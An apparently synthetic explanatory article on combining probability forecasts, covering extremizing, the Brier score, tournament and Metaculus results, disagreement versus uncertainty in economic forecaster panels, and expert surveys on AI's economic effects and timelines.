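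Suppose five forecasters start at 50%, and each reports 70% after looking into a question. If they all read the same document, their combined evidence supports only 70%, because the last four reports add nothing to the first. If each found an independent piece of evidence, each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they support odds of (7/3)⁵, about 69 to 1, or 98.6%. The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds all give 70% in both cases.

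When people share part of their evidence, the group's probability should fall between the figures for fully shared and fully independent evidence. Suppose five people each say 70%, and half of each person's evidence, measured in log odds, comes from a document they have all read, while the other half is known only to that person. The group should count the document once and each private half separately. That makes 0.5 + 5 × 0.5 = 3 times one person's log odds, so the odds are (7/3)³, about 13 to 1, or 93%. If four fifths of the evidence came from the document, the group's probability should be 82%.

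*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) begins with a scene from the film *Zero Dark Thirty*. The director of the CIA asks a small group whether Osama bin Laden is in a certain compound. The deputy director says 60%, and everyone else agrees except one officer, who says 95% but means 100%. If the people who said 60% had all read the same file, their agreement would be no reason to go higher. But if four of them had started at 50% and each reached 60% through separate sources, their combined evidence would support about 84%.

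Averaging can produce badly calibrated forecasts even when every forecaster is perfectly calibrated. In an example from *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014), someone picks a coin at random from a basket holding one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Two forecasters each see one flip and estimate the chance that the coin is two-headed. A forecaster who sees heads should say 2/3. If both saw the same flip, the group's estimate should also be 2/3, but if they saw different flips and both were heads, it should be 4/5.

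Now suppose they saw different flips, one heads and one tails. The forecasts are 2/3 and 0, with a mean of 1/3, but the coin is certainly fair. With separate flips, the coin is two-headed 80% of the time when the mean is 2/3 and never when the mean is 1/3, so both means are too close to 50%.

*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) extends a theorem by Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) and proves that a weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is never itself calibrated. The average is underconfident, meaning too close to the base rate (how often such events happen overall). *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (Powell, Satopää and colleagues, 2022) reports that later work extended the result to every method of combining forecasts that stays within the range of the individual forecasts.

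### Extremizing

The usual remedy is extremizing, which moves the pooled probability away from 50%. A common way to do this is to raise the pooled odds to a power *a*:

extremized odds = (pooled odds)^*a*

An exponent of 1 leaves the average unchanged. For the five forecasters at 70%, an exponent of 3 raises it to 93% and an exponent of 5 raises it to 98.6%. The right exponent depends on how much of their evidence is separate.

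Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, give another reason, besides separate evidence, to make the average more extreme. Probabilities can't go above 100%, so someone whose evidence supports 95% can overestimate by at most 5 points but underestimate by much more. Suppose three people have evidence that supports odds of 19 to 1. One reports those odds, one overstates them sevenfold and one understates them sevenfold. Their probabilities are 95%, 99.3% and 73%, and the mean is 89%, although their errors cancel in log odds. The median and the geometric mean of odds are both 95%.

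Separate evidence is a problem for all three pools, because each person rightly hedges against what they don't know, and averaging does not adjust for what the others know. Baron and colleagues suggest comparing the mean with the median to distinguish this effect from that of random error near the ends of the scale. If the mean needs more extremizing than the median, random error accounts for the extra amount.

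As with the two experts who both said 25%, whether the pool should move up or down depends on the probability people started from. Satopää and Ungar imagine a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The forecasters have evidence for rain, so the pool should move up from 30%, but ordinary extremizing would move it down towards 0%. For two people with separate evidence, Tammet and colleagues give a formula that multiplies their odds and divides by the starting odds, so that the starting odds count only once. If both start at 20% and say 30%, the result is 42%.

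This matters in geopolitical tournaments, where most of the events don't happen. If forecasters start from a low base rate, a pooled forecast of 30% may mean the event is more likely than usual. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, criticise earlier extremizing methods for ignoring the base rate or assuming that it is 50%. They tested a method that includes the base rate, using data on more than a million home loans (8.5% ended in default) and about 73,000 used cars (12.3% were defective). It combined the forecasts of three statistical models more accurately than existing methods did. The base rate for loans and cars can be calculated from past records, but it is much harder to work out for a question such as whether a particular government will fall.

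### The partial-information model

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar set out a model that relates the right amount of extremizing to how much information forecasters have in common. It represents information as a pool of tiny pieces, each of which counts for or against the event. The event happens if the whole pool adds up to a positive total, and everyone would give it a 50% chance before seeing any information. Each forecaster sees the total for part of the pool and reports the correct probability given that total. Everyone is therefore calibrated, and people disagree only because they use different information.

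In the simplest version, each of *N* forecasters uses the same share *δ* of the pool, and any two of them have a fraction *λ* of that share in common. The best pool first converts each probability to a probit, which is the point on a standard normal curve that has that much probability below it. This scale stretches the ends much as log odds do. It then averages the probits, multiplies the average by

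*γ*√(1 − *δ*) / √(1 − *γδ*), where *γ* = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*λ*)

and converts the result back to a probability. The following figures are for five forecasters who each use a tenth of the pool and report 70%:

| Information in common (*λ*) | Multiplier | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 70% |
| Half | 1.7 | 82% |
| A quarter | 2.7 | 92% |
| None | 6.7 | over 99.9% |

The 82% for half-shared information is lower than the 93% in the document example because the shared half probably supplies more than half of the evidence. In the document example, half of the evidence was known to come from the document, whereas nobody knows how strongly half-shared information points towards the event. Five people's private information would seldom all point the same way by chance, so when all five agree, the shared half is probably responsible. If all five have the same half in common, the model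 attributes five sixths of each person's evidence to it.

The last figure in the table is higher than 98.6% because the model is based on a different assumption about separate evidence. In the model, each piece of information helps to decide the outcome, so five people who each know a separate tenth of the information have half of it between them.

The right multiplier also rises with the amount of information each person has. If the five forecasters shared half their information but each had 30% of the pool of information instead of 10%, the combined forecast would be 85% instead of 82%.

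Nobody knows *δ* or *λ*, so Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar estimate them from the forecasts on each question. They take forecasts far from 50% as a sign that people are well informed, and forecasts close together as a sign that they share information. Their method would therefore leave five identical forecasts of 70% at 70%, because it would treat the information as completely shared. That is a reasonable guess, but it would be much too low if the five people each had separate evidence of the same strength.

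They also prove that when people have different amounts of information, slightly extremizing the average probit is more likely to improve it than to make it worse. This holds however much the information overlaps, but the chance of improvement could be barely above half, and the proof assumes that every forecaster is calibrated.

### How the Brier score works

The usual measure of accuracy in these tests is the Brier score. For a forecast *p* on a yes/no question, it is

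(*p* − *o*)²

where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Mellers and colleagues use a version that adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so a forecast of 90% scores 0.02 or 1.62.

Forecasters who want a low score should report what they believe. Someone who thinks an event has probability *q* but reports *t* should expect a score of

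*q*(1 − *t*)² + (1 − *q*)*t*² = (*t* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

which is lowest when *t* = *q*.

Calibration alone isn't enough for a good score. If 19% of the events in a tournament happen, someone who says 19% every time is perfectly calibrated but can't tell likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score takes account of both abilities, because averaged over many questions it can be split into three parts:

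Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between the forecasts and how often the events happened, so a low value means good calibration. Resolution is higher when events given different probabilities happen at very different rates. Uncertainty is the score of someone who always forecasts the overall rate. In this example, that score is 0.19 × 0.81, or about 0.15. A forecaster can therefore become better calibrated and still get a worse Brier score, as *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) notes.

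The linear pool can't have a worse Brier score than its members have on average. By the same algebra that splits a pool's variance,

members' average score = pool's score + variance of members' forecasts

In the divided group of one hundred people from the beginning, half gave the bill a 10% chance and half gave it 90%. If the bill passes, the first half score 0.81 and the second half score 0.01, an average of 0.41. The variance of their forecasts is 0.16, so the pool scores 0.41 − 0.16 = 0.25. If the bill fails, the two halves swap scores, and the average and the pool's score stay the same.

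The unanimous group's pool also scores 0.25. The score depends only on the pooled probability and the outcome, so even an excellent record over many questions is no evidence that anyone believes the pooled probabilities. With extremizing, the most accurate figure may be one that everyone in the group would reject, such as 98.6% for five people who each say 70%.

A better score also doesn't show why a pool improved. Pooling might have cancelled random errors, corrected a bias or combined information that different forecasters held. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, used a statistical model to measure these three effects separately for a wide range of pooling methods.

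Averaging log odds has no such guarantee, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) points out. Suppose one person says 99.9%, another says 50%, and the event doesn't happen. Their scores average 0.62. The linear pool is about 75% and scores 0.56, but the geometric mean of odds gives 97% and scores 0.94. The case for averaging log odds therefore depends on how it performs on real questions.

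### Tests on geopolitical questions

In 2011, IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, started a tournament in which university teams competed to forecast world events. The Good Judgment Project, which won, recruited thousands of volunteers to answer questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) used forecasts from more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical events. Its method raises the geometric mean of odds to an exponent fitted to the data. This method had a better Brier score than the mean, the median, the plain geometric mean of odds, and a linear pool extremized in a different way. The plain geometric mean of odds also beat the mean and the median.

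The best exponent was somewhere between 1.161 and 3.921. Across that range, a pooled figure of 70% would become anything from 73% to 97%. Even the top of the range is low for a large crowd. If a hundred calibrated people started at 50% and had entirely separate evidence, the right exponent would be 100. An exponent below 4 suggests that the forecasters either shared most of their evidence or were overconfident, but we can't tell which from the exponent alone.

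Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar tested their own model on 44 "superforecasters", people chosen for their accuracy in the tournament's first year. In the second year, the superforecasters made forecasts about 123 events, 23 of which happened. Each event had 17 to 34 forecasts.

| Pool | Brier score | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.132 | 0.026 | 0.045 |
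| Geometric mean of odds | 0.128 | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| Average probit | 0.128 | 0.023 | 0.047 |
| Partial-information model | 0.123 | 0.020 | 0.049 |

The model had the best score without using any past results, and it improved on the mean in both calibration and resolution. The improvement of 0.009 is small in absolute terms, but the mean itself was only 0.020 better than always forecasting the overall rate, which would have scored 0.152. With 123 events, a few surprising outcomes could change the ranking. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar present the test as a simple illustration, not a thorough evaluation.

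### Tests on Metaculus

Another comparison used 847 resolved yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, where a typical question had about 78 forecasters. It also used a log score, −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability given to what actually happened. The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 99% has a log score twice as bad as a forecast of 90% (4.6 against 2.3), while its Brier score is only about a fifth worse.

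| Pool | Brier score, equal weights | Brier score, recent forecasts weighted more | Log score, recent forecasts weighted more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.138 | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 | 0.380 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Geometric mean of odds, exponent 2.5 | 0.131 | 0.115 | 0.386 |

The geometric mean of odds beat the mean and the median in every column, but giving more weight to recent forecasts made a bigger difference than the choice of pooling method. An exponent of 2.5 barely changed the Brier score but clearly worsened the log score, which suggests that it made some of the pool's wrong forecasts too extreme.

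On recent questions, the pool extremized with an exponent of 1.5 scored best. But anyone who tries several exponents on past questions will find one that helps, unless the pool was already perfectly calibrated. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* gives this freedom as a reason to be sceptical of extremizing. Metaculus forecasters also became less underconfident, going from 22% before 2020 to 4% afterwards by the site's own measure, so an exponent fitted to the early questions would have been too high for the later ones.

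A fairer test used an exponent chosen from the previous 100 questions and applied it to the next ones. Over about 200 questions, the extremized pool was only marginally better than the plain geometric mean of odds. This may be because Metaculus users can see the community's forecast before making their own, so their forecasts may already reflect much of what others know.

### When extremizing makes a pool worse

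Shared information can make even the plain average too extreme. Lichtendahl and colleagues give an example in which two experts estimate the chance that the next borrower will default. Before seeing any loans, both consider every default rate equally likely, so an expert who has seen *k* defaults in *n* loans should say (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Each expert sees two loans, and they have one loan in common. Both of the first expert's loans ended in default, so she says 75%. The second expert saw the shared default and one loan that was repaid, so he says 50%.

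The average is 62.5%. But together the two experts have seen three loans with two defaults, so the right figure is 3/5, or 60%. The average is too high because it counts the shared default twice, and extremizing would raise it further. If both experts had said 75%, the right figure would have been 80%. So even when the amount of shared information is the same, whether to extremize the average or move it toward 50% depends on the experts' answers.

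In the tournament, Mellers and colleagues compared people who worked alone with people who worked in teams and could share articles and reasons. They also put the 60 best forecasters from the first year into five elite teams of twelve. The following are individuals' average Brier scores in the second year, on the scale from 0 to 2:

| | First week of a question | Last week |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.26 |
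| In a team, no training | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters in elite teams | 0.25 | 0.07 |

The first two groups were largely assigned at random, so the gap between them is good evidence that working in a team helped. The superforecasters were selected for skill, so their lead can't be attributed to teamwork alone. Once a team has discussed its evidence, each member's forecast includes much of what the others know, so pooling the forecasts adds less.

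According to Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, the average forecast of a superforecaster team often needs little or no extremizing, because superforecasters know a great deal and share most of it. In their own test, the pool that extremized most did score best among superforecasters. But that pool combined 44 people, too many for one team of twelve, so it drew on several teams, which may have had different information.

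In the project's data, forecasts from people who considered themselves more expert also seemed to need less extremizing. This only weakly supports the model, which can fit either result depending on how much information the experts are assumed to share. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar also expect the need for extremizing to increase with expertise if the overlap in information stays the same.

Overconfidence is the other common reason not to extremize. Suppose two people have separate evidence and both multiply their log odds by *k*. Tammet and colleagues show that the right exponent for their geometric mean of odds is then 2/*k*. This is 2 if they are calibrated (*k* = 1), but only one half if *k* is 4, in which case the pool should move towards 50%. With *k* at 4, if each person's evidence supports odds of 2 to 1, both will report 16 to 1, or 94%, although their combined evidence supports only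 4 to 1, or 80%. Estimating *k* requires past results, because a confident forecast looks the same whether or not the evidence justifies it.

### The newest tests

Recent tests often use forecasts from language models instead of people. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that searches for documents, basing each new search on what it has already found. In a modest sample, its forecasts were highly competitive with the consensus of liquid prediction markets, which combines the views of many traders.

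*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* favors averaging log odds across repeated runs of the same system, because that worked better on its test questions. This method keeps the pooled forecast further from 50% when the runs agree, and it limits the damage from a failed run. If four runs say 95% and a fifth fails and returns 50%, the mean is 86%, but averaging log odds gives 91%.

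This is a good reason to choose a pooling method that failed runs don't distort much, but it isn't a reason to extremize the result. Runs of one model share training data and may make the same mistakes, so five runs that all give 70% are much more like five people who have read the same document than five people with separate evidence.

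## Panels of economic forecasters: disagreement and uncertainty

Forecasting tournaments mostly collect one probability per question from each person. In some panels of economists, the same people answer for years and report whole probability distributions, and the outcomes become known. Researchers can therefore separate disagreement between forecasters from each forecaster's own uncertainty, and compare both with what happened.

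### The surveys

The US Survey of Professional Forecasters began in 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took it over in 1990. Each quarter, about 40 forecasters give single figures for variables such as growth, unemployment and interest rates, and assign probabilities to ranges of annual inflation and output growth. The Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters* page provides means, medians and each person's answers. It identifies forecasters by ID number instead of name, so researchers can still follow one person from quarter to quarter.

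The European Central Bank has run a similar survey since 1999. *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement* (Rich and Tracy, 2018) reports that a little over 40 forecasters from banks and other institutions answer on average. Each forecaster gives a single figure and a histogram for each of growth, inflation and unemployment. The histogram is a set of probabilities for ranges such as 1.0% to 1.4%, with the lowest and highest ranges open-ended.

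The average distribution for the US in the Philadelphia Fed's *Probability Variables* file gives the forecasters' mean probability for each range. This is a linear pool, so separating disagreement among forecasters from each forecaster's own uncertainty requires the individual histograms.

Those histograms have flaws. In early 2009, the lowest range for euro-area growth was "−1% or less", and many forecasters expected something worse. With no lower range to choose, they put most of their probability in that one, which made them look very certain. Participation is also patchy. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) reports that the median US panelist contributes for about 16 quarters. *Measuring Uncertainty of a Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Heterogeneity* (Lahiri, Peng and Sheng, 2021) finds that nearly 70% of the forecasts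 US panelists could have made between 1991 and 2017 are missing.

### Can disagreement stand in for uncertainty?

Most economic surveys collect only a single figure from each forecaster, so researchers have often used the spread of those figures to measure how uncertain forecasters are. The two groups of ten inflation forecasters showed why this can fail. Krueger and Nolte (2015) recall that Zarnowitz and Lambros made this point in 1987.

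Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement*, work out how the two should be related. They split each forecaster's error into two parts:

error of forecaster *i* = *λ* + *ε*ᵢ

Here *λ* is the effect of shocks that hit after everyone has answered, such as a war or a bank failure, and it is the same for all forecasters. The other part, the personal error *ε*ᵢ, comes from forecaster *i*'s own model and judgement. If the personal errors average zero and are independent of one another and of the common shocks, the variance of a typical forecaster's error is the variance of *λ* plus the average variance of the personal errors.

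In a large group the personal errors cancel out in the mean forecast, which misses only by *λ*. The distance between one person's forecast and the mean is then that person's own error, so the variance of the forecasts around their mean equals the average variance of the personal errors. This gives

uncertainty = disagreement + variance of common shocks

Suppose common shocks have a variance of 1 and personal errors a variance of 0.25, so that uncertainty is 1.25. If a financial crisis raises the variance of common shocks to 4, uncertainty rises to 4.25, but disagreement stays at 0.25. Disagreement is therefore a good guide to changes in uncertainty only while the variance of common shocks is steady. The forecast horizon matters too, because more shocks can occur in two years than in three months.

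"Uncertainty" here means the expected size of a randomly chosen forecaster's error. Forecasters who knew how large their errors tend to be would report distributions with a variance of 1.25. The linear pool of those distributions would have a variance of 1.5, because pooling adds disagreement to a variance that already includes it. The mean forecast's error has a variance of only 1, so the pool is too wide, as linear pools usually are when their members are calibrated.

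The formula describes a typical forecaster, and real ones may differ. Lahiri and colleagues tested whether everyone's personal errors have the same variance. If they do, the average of the forecasters' typical errors equals the square root of the average of their squares. If they don't, the simple average is lower. For example, with typical errors of 1 and 3 points, the simple average is 2 and the other figure is 2.24. In the US survey the gap was very small but statistically significant in almost all cases, so the forecasters are not interchangeable.

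For US households, the gap was between 2% and 14%. However, each "household" in that test was the average answer of about 13 people of the same sex and similar age and income, so the test measures differences between these groups but not within them.

### What euro-area forecasters report

For each forecaster in each quarter, Rich and Tracy measured uncertainty as the width of the middle half of the person's distribution, and disagreement as the average distance between the person's single-figure forecast and everyone else's. Disagreement accounted for only 0.6% of the variation in uncertainty about growth, 0.5% for inflation and 0.1% for unemployment, which suggests that it is a poor stand-in for uncertainty.

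They also compared whole distributions, using the area between two people's cumulative curves. Disagreement measured this way accounted for more of the variation, between 5% and 10%. But that share fell to between 0.5% and 2.6% after they allowed for lasting differences between people and for changes that affected everyone.

Uncertainty and disagreement turn out to have different sources:

| | Variation due to who is answering | Variation due to the quarter |
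|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about growth | 48% | 8% |
| Uncertainty about inflation | 46% | 11% |
| Uncertainty about unemployment | 39% | 12% |
| Disagreement about growth | 6% | 44% |
| Disagreement about inflation | 9% | 29% |
| Disagreement about unemployment | 8% | 36% |

Reporting a wide or narrow distribution seems to be largely a personal habit. Of the quarter of forecasters most uncertain about growth in one survey, 75% were still in that group in the next. The corresponding figure for disagreement was 33%. An average distribution can therefore widen when a habitually cautious forecaster joins the panel or a confident one skips a round, even if nobody has become less sure.

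These results don't contradict Lahiri and Sheng's formula, which is about the size of errors. Reported distributions match the size of errors only if forecasters are calibrated, and Rich and Tracy (2017), in *The Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement and Their Roles in Economic Prediction*, cite evidence that euro-area forecasters are overconfident. They also found that people who disagreed more with the rest of the panel made less accurate forecasts, but people who reported more uncertainty did not make less accurate single-figure forecasts. Disagreement was thus the better guide to errors, even though it was a poor guide to how sure people claimed to be. This is partly arithmetic, since someone far from everybody else will usually be further from the truth.

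Lahiri and Sheng's model of how forecasters learn is less successful at predicting when disagreement tracks uncertainty. It implies a closer link in calm periods, but when Rich and Tracy looked separately at the years before 2008 and after 2009, disagreement explained little of the uncertainty in either period.

Some studies of the whole US panel over time have found a positive link between average uncertainty and disagreement, and others have found a very weak one. In a Bank of England survey, Boero and colleagues found a strong link once they included the financial crisis, but it came mainly from the start of the crisis. They concluded that large changes in disagreement are a useful guide to uncertainty, but small ones are unreliable.

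### A slow consensus of fast forecasters

Economists often call the mean forecast the "consensus". Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, tested whether it responds properly to news. Their method compares the latest revision of a forecast with the error that remains:

outcome − forecast = *a* + *b* × revision

If forecasts use all the available information, a revision does not predict the remaining error, and *b* is zero. If *b* is 0.5, a forecast that has just gone up by one point should, on average, have gone up by 1.5. A positive *b* therefore means under-reaction, and a negative *b* means over-reaction.

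Coibion and Gorodnichenko found a positive *b* for the consensus on inflation and other variables. Bordalo and colleagues applied the same test to individual forecasters, using 22 series of forecasts from the US survey and from Blue Chip, a commercial survey of about 40 financial institutions. They found that individuals usually over-reacted, even though the consensus usually under-reacted.

A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose everyone expects growth of 2%, and each forecaster then gets a private reading of the economy that includes some error. If the errors are typically as large as the differences between actual growth and 2%, the best forecast is halfway between 2% and the reading. Suppose also that growth will actually be 3%, and that half of the forecasters read 4% and half read 2%.

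If each forecaster moves halfway from the old forecast of 2% to their own reading, those who read 4% forecast 3%, and those who read 2% stay at 2%. The consensus rises to 2.5%, half a point below the true figure of 3%. Someone who saw all the readings would forecast their average, 3%, but each forecaster sees only one and is right to move only part of the way. The consensus therefore adjusts too slowly even though no forecaster has made a mistake.

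These people pass the individual test, as they should. Those who revised up to 3% were right. Those who stayed at 2% were too low this time, but when growth turns out to be 1%, half the panel will also be at 2%, which will be too high. Over many such occasions, the size of a person's revision doesn't predict their error.

Now suppose everyone over-reacts and revises by 50% more than they should, moving three quarters of the way to their reading. Those who read 4% forecast 3.5%, which is half a point too high. The others still forecast 2%. The consensus is 2.75%, which is closer to the truth than before but still too low.

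The coefficients follow from two numbers. Let *K* be the share of the distance that each person should move towards their reading, and *G* the share that they do move. Then

*b* for individuals = *K*/*G* − 1

*b* for the consensus = 1/*G* − 1

The formulas differ because errors in the readings cancel out in a large group, so the consensus ought to move the whole way.

| | *K* | *G* | *b* for individuals | *b* for the consensus |
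|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy readings, correct reaction | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Noisy readings, over-reaction by 50% | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| Precise readings, over-reaction by 50% | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.33 | −0.17 |

Individuals over-react and the consensus under-reacts whenever *G* lies between *K* and 1. With precise readings, the consensus over-reacts too. A positive coefficient for the consensus is therefore no evidence that any individual is slow to react, since it can occur when individuals react correctly or too much.

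In Bordalo and colleagues' full model, which covers many quarters, forecasters exaggerate the probability of whatever their news has made more likely. The measure of exaggeration averages about 0.5 across the series, which means that forecasts react to news about 50% more than they should, as in the second row of the table. When the same value is used for every series, the model captures about half of the differences between series in how slowly the consensus reacts.

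### Other explanations

Bordalo and colleagues found that individuals under-reacted rather than over-reacted in a few series, including short-term interest rates, and their model can't explain this. Other researchers found that individual analysts under-react when they forecast companies' earnings one year ahead. Even the consensus over-reacts in forecasts of long-term earnings growth.

Broer and Kohlhas (2018) also found individual over-reaction in forecasts of growth and inflation, but attribute it to overconfidence. Forecasters who think their private readings are more precise than they are will move too far towards them, and the coefficients in the example will be the same. Bordalo and colleagues reply that forecasters also over-react to prominent public news, and that overconfidence in private information doesn't explain cases where the consensus over-reacts.

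Forecasters may also have reasons not to report what they believe. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) pointed out that in a contest where only the most accurate forecaster wins, forecasters gain by standing out, which they do by putting too much weight on private information. This incentive should matter less in the US survey, which is anonymous, than in Blue Chip, which publishes names. Fuhrer (2019), however, found that forecasters in the US survey later tended to revise toward the consensus, down if they had been above it and up if they had been below it.

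Typing errors can look like over-reaction. A forecaster who means 2.5% but types 3.5% makes the revision one point too high and the outcome minus the forecast one point too low, which pushes *b* below zero. Bordalo and colleagues checked their results for this kind of error, and for differences between forecasters. Those differences matter because a single coefficient estimated from everyone's forecasts is also a group statistic. It could be negative if most people over-react a little, or if a few over-react a lot and the rest react correctly.

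### Economists on the effects of AI

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used whole distributions to find out what experts disagree about. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Of the 4,866 economists and AI experts invited, 147 (3%) finished it, and the researchers kept 121 of their responses. They weighted the economists by experience and region to resemble those invited, but weighting can't correct for a special interest in AI among people willing to spend a day on the subject.

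Respondents gave probabilities to three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, economists gave 39% to slow progress, 47% to moderate and 14% to rapid. They also forecast the economy overall and under each scenario:

| Economists' median forecast | Overall | If AI progress is rapid |
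|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Share of adults working or looking for work, 2050 | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Share of wealth held by the richest 10% of households, 2050 | 75% | 80% |

The AI experts expected more growth in the late 2040s if progress is rapid, with a median forecast of 5.3% a year. Even that is far below the 30% that some writers consider possible.

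The economists' median growth forecasts for 2025–2029 were 2.0% for slow progress, 2.6% for moderate and 3.3% for rapid. Weighted by the mean probabilities of the scenarios, these average 2.47%, very close to the overall median of 2.5%. The medians could therefore almost be one person's forecasts, though this was not guaranteed, because each median can come from a different economist.

Karger and colleagues combined the distributions in two ways. For their main results, they took the median of everyone's 10th percentiles, the median of everyone's 90th percentiles, and so on. To show disagreement, they fitted a curve to each person's percentiles and took the linear pool. For growth in 2025–2029, the two methods give these ranges from the 10th to the 90th percentile:

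| | Median of each percentile | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 1.0% to 4.0% | 0.7% to 4.6% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1.2% to 5.5% | 1.2% to 6.4% |

The linear pool is wider because it also includes disagreement.

They then split the pool's variance into within-person uncertainty and disagreement, as in the example of the two dates, and split each of these again by scenario. For growth in 2025–2029, the shares were:

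| | Within-person uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| About growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| About which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Most of the spread comes from each economist's own uncertainty, so the pool resembles its members much more than the pool of 2035 and 2065 did. The remaining disagreement is about growth within a scenario. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts differ mainly over what capable AI would do to the economy, and much less over how soon it will arrive. Cunningham (2025) had argued the opposite, that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics".

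The economists do disagree about the pace of AI. A quarter of them put the probability of rapid progress at 6.7% or less, and another quarter put it at 20% or more. But they expect rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth, so moving from 6.7% to 20% would raise an economist's overall growth forecast by only about 0.13 points. If they expected rapid progress to bring 30% growth, the same disagreement would produce much larger differences in their forecasts. The finding therefore depends on these economists expecting modest effects.

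The 16.1% also includes disagreements unrelated to AI, such as different views on trade or an ageing population. Some of it clearly does concern AI, because economists differ more about growth when they assume rapid progress. The middle half of their forecasts runs from 2.9% to 4.5% in the rapid scenario, but only from 1.5% to 2.2% in the slow one. A more direct measure of disagreement about AI would be how much the gap between each economist's rapid and slow forecasts varies across economists.

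Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people who both assume "rapid" progress may imagine different AI systems, so some apparent disagreement about economics could be disagreement about AI. They think this effect is small, because the respondents' written explanations described broadly similar scenarios. They also had to leave out 11% to 21% of the economists' distributions, depending on the question, because the person's overall distribution was too narrow to be consistent with their distribution for rapid progress and the probability they gave that scenario.

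Disagreement matters more in forecasts of the distant future. For the share of adults working or looking for work, disagreement within scenarios accounts for 12% of the variance in 2030 and 40% in 2050. The median of 55% for 2050 under rapid progress therefore describes individual economists' views less well than the medians for 2030. The linear pool for that question runs from about 45% to 65%. At the lower end, tens of millions of people would have left the workforce.

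## Surveys of AI researchers: building one timeline from thousands of answers

Panels of economists answer the same questions for years and usually learn the outcomes soon afterwards, but most surveys about advanced AI question each person once, about events that may be decades away. The best known is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the most quoted result of the 2023 round, AI researchers supposedly gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, took that year from a curve that no respondent drew or saw.

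### From three answers to a curve

In October 2023, the researchers wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. A total of 2,778 people took part, 15% of those with a working address. To keep the survey short, most questions went to a random subset of participants. For "high-level machine intelligence", 1,714 people estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For "full automation of labor", 774 estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions asked what machines could do, not whether anyone would use them.

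Each person gave three pairs of dates and probabilities. A random half received the probabilities and said how many years it would take to reach each one. The other half received the dates and gave a probability for each. The median answers come from a reanalysis of the data by Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*:

| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
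| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

The survey team removed sets of answers in which the probability fell as time went on, a mistake that 196 people made at least once. When people wrote "never" or "infinity" instead of a number of years, the team entered 100 million years.

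They then fitted a gamma curve to each person's three points. A gamma curve starts at 0% today and rises smoothly towards 100%. Two numbers determine its shape, so it can match two of a person's points but usually misses the third. The fitting procedure minimised the sum of squared differences between stated and fitted probabilities, which treats a move from 90% to nearly 100% as no worse than a move from 50% to 60%. One respondent gave a 90% chance that an event would happen within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which multiplied the odds by 777. Adamczewski considers more than 15% of the fits extremely poor. In the worst fits, the curve matches two points exactly and lies far from the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% point.

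The curves also extend far beyond the answers. At least 15% of the people who gave probabilities for automating every occupation answered 0% even for 50 years ahead. Their answers give no date at which automation becomes likely, but the fitting procedure still assigns their curves a value for 2100 and every later year.

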